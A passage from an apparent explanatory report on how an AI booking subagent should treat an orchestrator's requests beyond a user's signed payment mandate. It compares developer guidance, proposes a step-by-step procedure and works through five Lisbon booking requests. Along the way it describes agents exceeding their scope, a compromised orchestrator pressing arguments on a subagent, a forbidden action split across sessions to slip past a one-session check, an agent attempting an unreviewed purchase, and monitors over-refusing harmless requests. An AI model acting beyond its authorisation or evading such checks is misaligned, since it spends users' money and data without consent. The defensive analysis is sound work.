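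Aviv and colleagues list a threat in which several subagents each take a valid step, but the steps together produce a mandate broader than the user intended. Their scanner for AP2 weaknesses missed this threat in every run on their own test system.

Muruaga's record of past actions covers one session, so an agent can get a forbidden combination of actions past the check by spreading it over two sessions. The orchestrator's request (d) would also span sessions, since it would have Ana's passport saved now for use in later bookings. The software would begin the next booking with an empty record, which would not show that an earlier session had stored the passport without her permission.

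## How a subagent should treat each part of the request

Checks outside the model leave some decisions to the subagent, possibly including whether to save Ana's passport. Language model developers publish documents on how their models should act in such cases. These documents cover part of what the subagent should do, and a procedure can cover most of the rest.

### What developers tell their models

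OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires a model acting for someone to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope sets out which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording it in fields such as `max_cost` and `latest_time`, so the record would look much like an unsigned mandate.

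The model must keep to this scope even when a further action seems to be in the user's interest, and only "the original user or developer" can approve a wider one. A model that delegates work must also make sure every subagent operates under the same scope. Ana's assistant should therefore not have asked the subagent to buy the insurance, and its message cannot widen what the subagent may do.

The same rule covers relayed approvals. If the assistant writes "Ana has approved the insurance", it is reporting an approval it has no authority to give. The subagent still has to check with Ana or find a record the assistant could not have written.

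OpenAI also tells models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, but never to pursue goals in ways that aren't "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". An instruction to buy a ticket from Ana's seller logically dictates choosing a seat, but not buying insurance.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model for flights, a hotel and ground transportation for a business trip to London. Before booking, the model lists what it plans to reserve, with a total budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish, and asks the user whether this is right. Insurance is not on the list, so adding it later would require a new approval even if the total stayed under $4,000.

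OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the framework now rests on faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people value rather than following instructions literally. An orchestrator could cite this to support its add-on requests. But according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model still may not cross agreed limits, even to benefit the user. In one example from the new edition, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must stop if the supplier's bank details change. The amount is within the limit, but the payment may no longer be the one the user intended.

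The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the rule that a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Under the new edition, models also should not get around restrictions by delegating. "Ana would want insurance" is a prediction, and having the booking subagent buy it would be using delegation to get around a restriction.

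OpenAI's rules leave open whose words the subagent should treat as the user's. An instruction's authority depends on its role in the conversation, which the application sets. A user message has authority, but tool output has none by default. If the application delivers the orchestrator's message as a user message, the model receives the request to save the passport as if Ana had typed it. The booking service's developer can prevent this by passing the orchestrator's text as untrusted data, but would then have to state separately that the orchestrator may choose among the flights Ana's mandate allows.

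OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an exception for tool outputs, which models may sometimes treat as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The hotel search would probably qualify, and the stored passport would not. Whether the insurance qualifies depends on what Ana intended, which is the point in dispute.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarizes the October 2026 changelog, which makes controlling side effects a user-level principle, meaning that users can explicitly override it. An orchestrator whose messages arrive in the user's role might therefore be able to switch off this safeguard.

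Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behavior that the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It makes an exception for three conditions, under which clear rules make the most sense:

- errors are severe enough that people need to be able to predict and evaluate what the model does;
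- the model's judgment may not be robust enough;
- the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model.

Storing the passport meets all three conditions. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, benchmarks show that models often treat silence as permission, and a compromised orchestrator could keep trying arguments until one worked. The hotel search meets none. The insurance meets the last two, but a mistake would cost Ana 38 euros at most, which is a reason to ask her rather than refuse outright. The conditions help determine how strict the subagent should be with each request, but they can't show what Ana authorized.

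Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. A company that runs a booking subagent should therefore also write the rules into the subagent's instructions and, where it can, into the surrounding software.

### A procedure for the receiving agent

The following steps combine ideas from the protocols, agency law and the developers' guidance. They are a proposal and still need testing as a whole.

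1. Split the message into single actions. For each one, note what would change, for whom, at what cost and for how long.
2. Match each action to the signed terms. An action matches only if a term permits that kind of action and every limit on it holds. Record which term it is.
3. For an unmatched action, find out whether the signed action is possible without it. The subagent should check this itself, for example at the seller's checkout, and not take the orchestrator's word. If there is no way around the action, it is an incidental step, and the subagent should choose the version that costs least and reveals least.
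4. Judge whatever remains as if the orchestrator had shown no mandate. The action may be open to anyone, the company that runs the subagent may permit it, or Ana may have agreed to it in a record that the subagent can check. Any prohibitions in the mandate still apply.
5. Weigh the cost, how easily somebody could undo the action, and its effects on other people. Do this for everything Ana did not expressly sign for, including incidental steps.
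6. Proceed, seek direct confirmation or a new mandate, or decline.
7. Carry out the authorized part without waiting for answers about the rest.
8. Report to Ana and to the orchestrator which actions the mandate covered, which it did not, and what happened to each.

The table shows how steps 2 to 6 fit together.

| Basis for the action | Cheap, easy to undo, affects only Ana | Costly, lasting or affects others |
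|---|---|---|
| A signed term covers it | Proceed | Proceed, unless the facts have changed since she signed |
| The signed action needs it | Proceed and report | Ask Ana first |
| Other authority covers it | Proceed and report | Ask whoever holds that authority |
| Nobody has authorized it | Ask Ana if she is likely to want it, otherwise skip it | Decline, and do it only under a new mandate |

No box in the bottom row contains an instruction to proceed. When somebody has given permission, low stakes can make it unnecessary to ask a question, but they are not a substitute for permission.

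A developer can apply step 4 literally by sending the leftover requests to a fresh copy of the model without the mandate or the orchestrator's argument about its spirit, so that neither can influence the decision. The fresh copy would still need a list of the mandate's prohibitions and a statement that Ana has not authorized these actions, since it may otherwise assume there are no limits.

Whether Ana should confirm an action or sign a new mandate depends on who needs to see her approval. If the subagent can act with its own access, her direct answer is enough. If the seller's software checks mandates, she has to sign a new one that the seller can verify.

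Step 7 has an exception when carrying out the authorized part would rule out something Ana still has to decide, such as whether to buy an extra that the seller offers only at checkout. The subagent can then ask her and delay the purchase for as long as the fare lasts. If she doesn't answer in time, it should buy the ticket alone, because that is what she signed for.

### The five Lisbon requests

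| Request | Basis | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Ticket at 362 euros | Signed term | Buy it |
| (b) Free seat | The purchase needs it | Choose one |
| (c) Insurance at 38 euros | None | Leave it out and ask Ana |
| (d) Save card and passport | None | Decline and report |
| (e) Hotel prices | Open to anyone | Look them up |

For the ticket, the subagent checks every limit in the mandate and confirms that no other agent has already bought one.

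The seat passes step 3 because the seller's checkout requires one. If the free seats were all taken and the cheapest remaining seat cost 12 euros, Ana could not get this ticket without paying for a seat. The total of 374 euros would still be within her limit, so the subagent could reasonably pay and report the charge. It could not pay 12 euros for a window seat while free seats remained.

The insurance fails step 2 even though the total is exactly 400 euros. A price limit caps what an agent may spend on a permitted purchase, but it doesn't permit other purchases. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, a consumer advice article on ChatGPT's assistants, suggests telling them that a budget is "not authorization to buy something."

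Under the alternative reading, the agents could spend whatever remained below 400 euros, so a cheaper ticket would, oddly, let them buy more. With a 362-euro ticket they could add a 38-euro policy, and with a 250-euro ticket they could add a 150-euro hotel room. Ana set the limit to protect her money, so she should keep whatever the agents save on the fare.

The insurance also fails step 3, because the seller will sell the ticket without it. If the checkout ticks the insurance box by default, the subagent should untick it. The answer would be different if the seller's only fare included insurance at a single price of, say, 380 euros, because the insurance would then be part of the ticket and not a separate purchase.

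The remaining item is travel insurance, a cheap extra that Ana may well want. The subagent buys the ticket and sends her one message: "Your assistant suggested travel insurance for 38 euros. I have not bought it. Would you like it?" This tells her who suggested the insurance and makes clear that the subagent won't buy it if she ignores the message. The message should also link to the policy's terms so that she can compare them with any cover she already has.

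Request (d) shows why the subagent should first split the message into actions. Using Ana's passport number once may be an incidental step, if the airline requires it for the booking. Keeping the number afterwards is a separate action that isn't needed to buy the ticket. The orchestrator would have no basis for asking for this without the mandate, and the consequences of keeping the number would last beyond 30 June.

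A saved card also removes a chance for the user to step in. NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping* reports that Amanda Williamson, AI director at Deloitte in New Zealand, asked Perplexity's agent to order the ingredients for a pavlova and expected it to show her the final order. Instead, it tried to buy them from a shop that had her card on file and required no security code. The purchase failed only because the card was out of date.

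The subagent should therefore decline to save either document, and it should tell Ana that it declined. It doesn't need to ask her, because she can book this trip without a saved profile and can sign a mandate for one whenever she likes.

The subagent may be able to look up hotel prices, since it would run the same search for anyone, even without a mandate. But this depends on how it searches. OpenAI says models should minimize side effects, including web requests that contain sensitive user data, so the search should use the city and dates but not Ana's name or passport number. The subagent should not log in to her accounts or hold a room. If the company that runs the subagent has restricted it to flights, it should decline for that reason, not because of the mandate.

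The subagent's report could then read, "I bought a return ticket for 362 euros under your signed permission. I chose a free seat, which the seller required. I did not buy the insurance your assistant suggested. I did not save your card or passport. I attached hotel prices." This keeps the basis for each item separate, so a later summary is less likely to describe all five as verified.

### Objections to the procedure

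Strict limits could make agents tiresome to use. Williamson also told the newspaper that agents were frustrating because they regularly asked for input, such as whether she wanted some research turned into a presentation. Refusing too much is also a fault, and Hu's monitors rejected many harmless requests. But in Ana's case, the procedure handles five requests with one question, and she gets her ticket whether or not she answers.

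The number of questions matters because OpenAI warns that needless prompts can teach users to confirm everything. A subagent can take this into account when it decides whether to ask. Let p be the chance that Ana wants the extra and approves it, and V its value to her. Let q be the chance that she approves something she would have refused if she had read carefully, L her loss in that case, and c the cost of interrupting her. Asking is worthwhile if

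pV − qL > c.

In both examples, c is 1 euro. For the insurance, if p is 55%, V is 10 euros, q is 5% and L is 38 euros, the left side is 5.50 − 1.90 = 3.60 euros. This is more than c, so the subagent should ask. For the saved passport, if p is 30%, V is 3 euros, q is 10% and L is 200 euros, the left side is 0.90 − 20 = −19.10 euros, so the subagent should not ask. These figures are illustrative, but they show that asking can do harm when a careless "yes" would be expensive. Every needless prompt also raises q for the prompts that follow.

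A subagent can use the formula to decide whether to ask, but not whether to act without asking. Asking early seems worthwhile, since agents in AuthorizationBench that consulted the user before they had overstepped seldom did so later, although this is only an association.

Ana doesn't have to foresee every detail, because filling in details is part of the subagent's job. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should do this in agentic work while carefully controlling side effects. The hard part is telling a detail from a further action. A useful test is whether the signed action itself requires the choice. Buying a ticket requires choosing a flight, but choosing an insurer becomes necessary only after somebody has decided to buy insurance.

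The orchestrator can use what it knows about Ana to settle real details. According to Infobae, OpenAI's 2026 edition allows a model comparing job offers to rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the user correct them. Similarly, Ana's assistant could choose a morning flight because she usually prefers one, and tell her that this is why.

Some events will still fall between the two. Suppose the airline cancels the flight while Ana is asleep. Accepting a free replacement on the same day arguably completes the purchase she signed for. Paying 60 euros more for a better connection would bring the total to 422 euros, so the subagent would have to pass it up, even if Ana would have accepted it at once. She can make this less likely on her next trip by signing broader terms, such as permission to spend up to 80 euros on rebooking.

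The idea of an incidental step can be abused. For example, a seller requires the buyer to choose a seat, the seat map requires an account, the account requires a traveler profile, and the profile has fields for a card and a passport. Each step follows from the one before, but by the end the subagent is carrying out request (d).

To prevent this, the subagent has to check whether each step is needed for the ticket, not just for the previous step. If the seller also lets people buy as guests, Ana's ticket doesn't need an account or any step that depends on one. The subagent should also test claims that something is required, since sellers profit from extras. For example, it can try to continue without choosing a seat and see whether the checkout stops it.

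If the seller does insist on an account with a stored passport, creating the account is an incidental step. But the account would outlast the mandate, so step 5 requires the subagent to ask Ana first. This is stricter than the American rule on human agents, which also allows acts that are incidental to the principal's objectives but not necessary.

The orchestrator may have authority that the mandate doesn't record. Ana may have told it aloud to add insurance, or she may be traveling for an employer that requires travelers to be insured. Step 4 allows for this if the subagent can check the authority, for example by reading the employer's policy in a system that the orchestrator can't edit. Even then, a policy requiring insurance doesn't show that Ana agreed to pay for it with her own card.

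If there is no such record, refusing an orchestrator that is telling the truth does less harm than complying with one that is not. An orchestrator with real authority can ask Ana to sign a second mandate or, if it has the tools, buy the policy itself. One without authority needs the subagent's cooperation and should not get it. This argument is weaker when Ana can't be reached, because an honest orchestrator may have no quick way to prove its case.

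### Three policies compared

A developer who wants something simpler could give the subagent a single policy. Under strict refusal, it does only what the signed terms name. Under purpose-based reading, it does whatever serves the aim behind them. The remaining option is to judge every add-on request on its own, as if no mandate existed. They lead to the following decisions on Ana's add-on requests:

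| Request | Strict refusal | Purpose-based reading | Judging add-ons on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Free seat | Refuse, so no ticket | Choose one | Ask Ana |
| (c) Insurance | Refuse | Buy it, if the aim is a trouble-free trip | Ask Ana |
| (d) Save card and passport | Refuse | Save them, if the aim includes later trips | Decline |
| (e) Hotel prices | Refuse | Look them up | Look them up |

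Nelson's and Kroehl's drafts come closest to strict refusal, though both let the user approve a refused action later. The policy is predictable and easy to audit. It suits a verifier, which only compares fields, but if a subagent follows it, Ana doesn't get her ticket. Users who keep running into refusals may also start to sign very broad mandates, which give a compromised orchestrator more authority than it could have gained through unsigned requests.

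The Restatement's rule on actual authority supports purpose-based reading, as does OpenAI's instruction to follow the spirit of a request, although OpenAI does not let the spirit override an agreed scope. Anthropic's general preference for judgment also favors it. This policy works well for the seat and for events that nobody predicted. Its weakness, as with the Restatement's rule, is that the answer on insurance depends on how broadly somebody states Ana's purpose. In a chain of agents, that is usually the orchestrator, which writes the message explaining what she wants. The policy works better for an assistant that has known its user for years and hears about its mistakes than for a booking subagent that receives one message and never hears from Ana again.

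None of the protocols or developers discussed here adopts the policy of judging each add-on entirely on its own. Hardy's work on the confused deputy supports the underlying idea that a program should specify which authority it relies on for each act. Tom's Guide gives consumers a similar rule for email, that approving one message does not approve later ones. Under this policy, an orchestrator gains nothing by showing a genuine mandate next to an unrelated request. But taken literally, the policy ignores the connection between the seat and the ticket, so Ana would have to approve a free seat. It also misses requests that are harmless individually but not together. One hotel search reveals little, but searches for hotels, cars, restaurants and clinics over the same dates could give several companies a fair picture of her trip. The subagent therefore has to consider add-on requests together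 as well as separately.

Under the procedure above, the subagent applies strict matching to what Ana signed, uses her purpose only to identify the steps her ticket needs, and judges everything else separately. This relies heavily on the subagent being able to ask her. If a company gives its subagent no direct channel to users, the subagent can only act or decline, and it would have to decline the insurance every time, even for users who wanted it.
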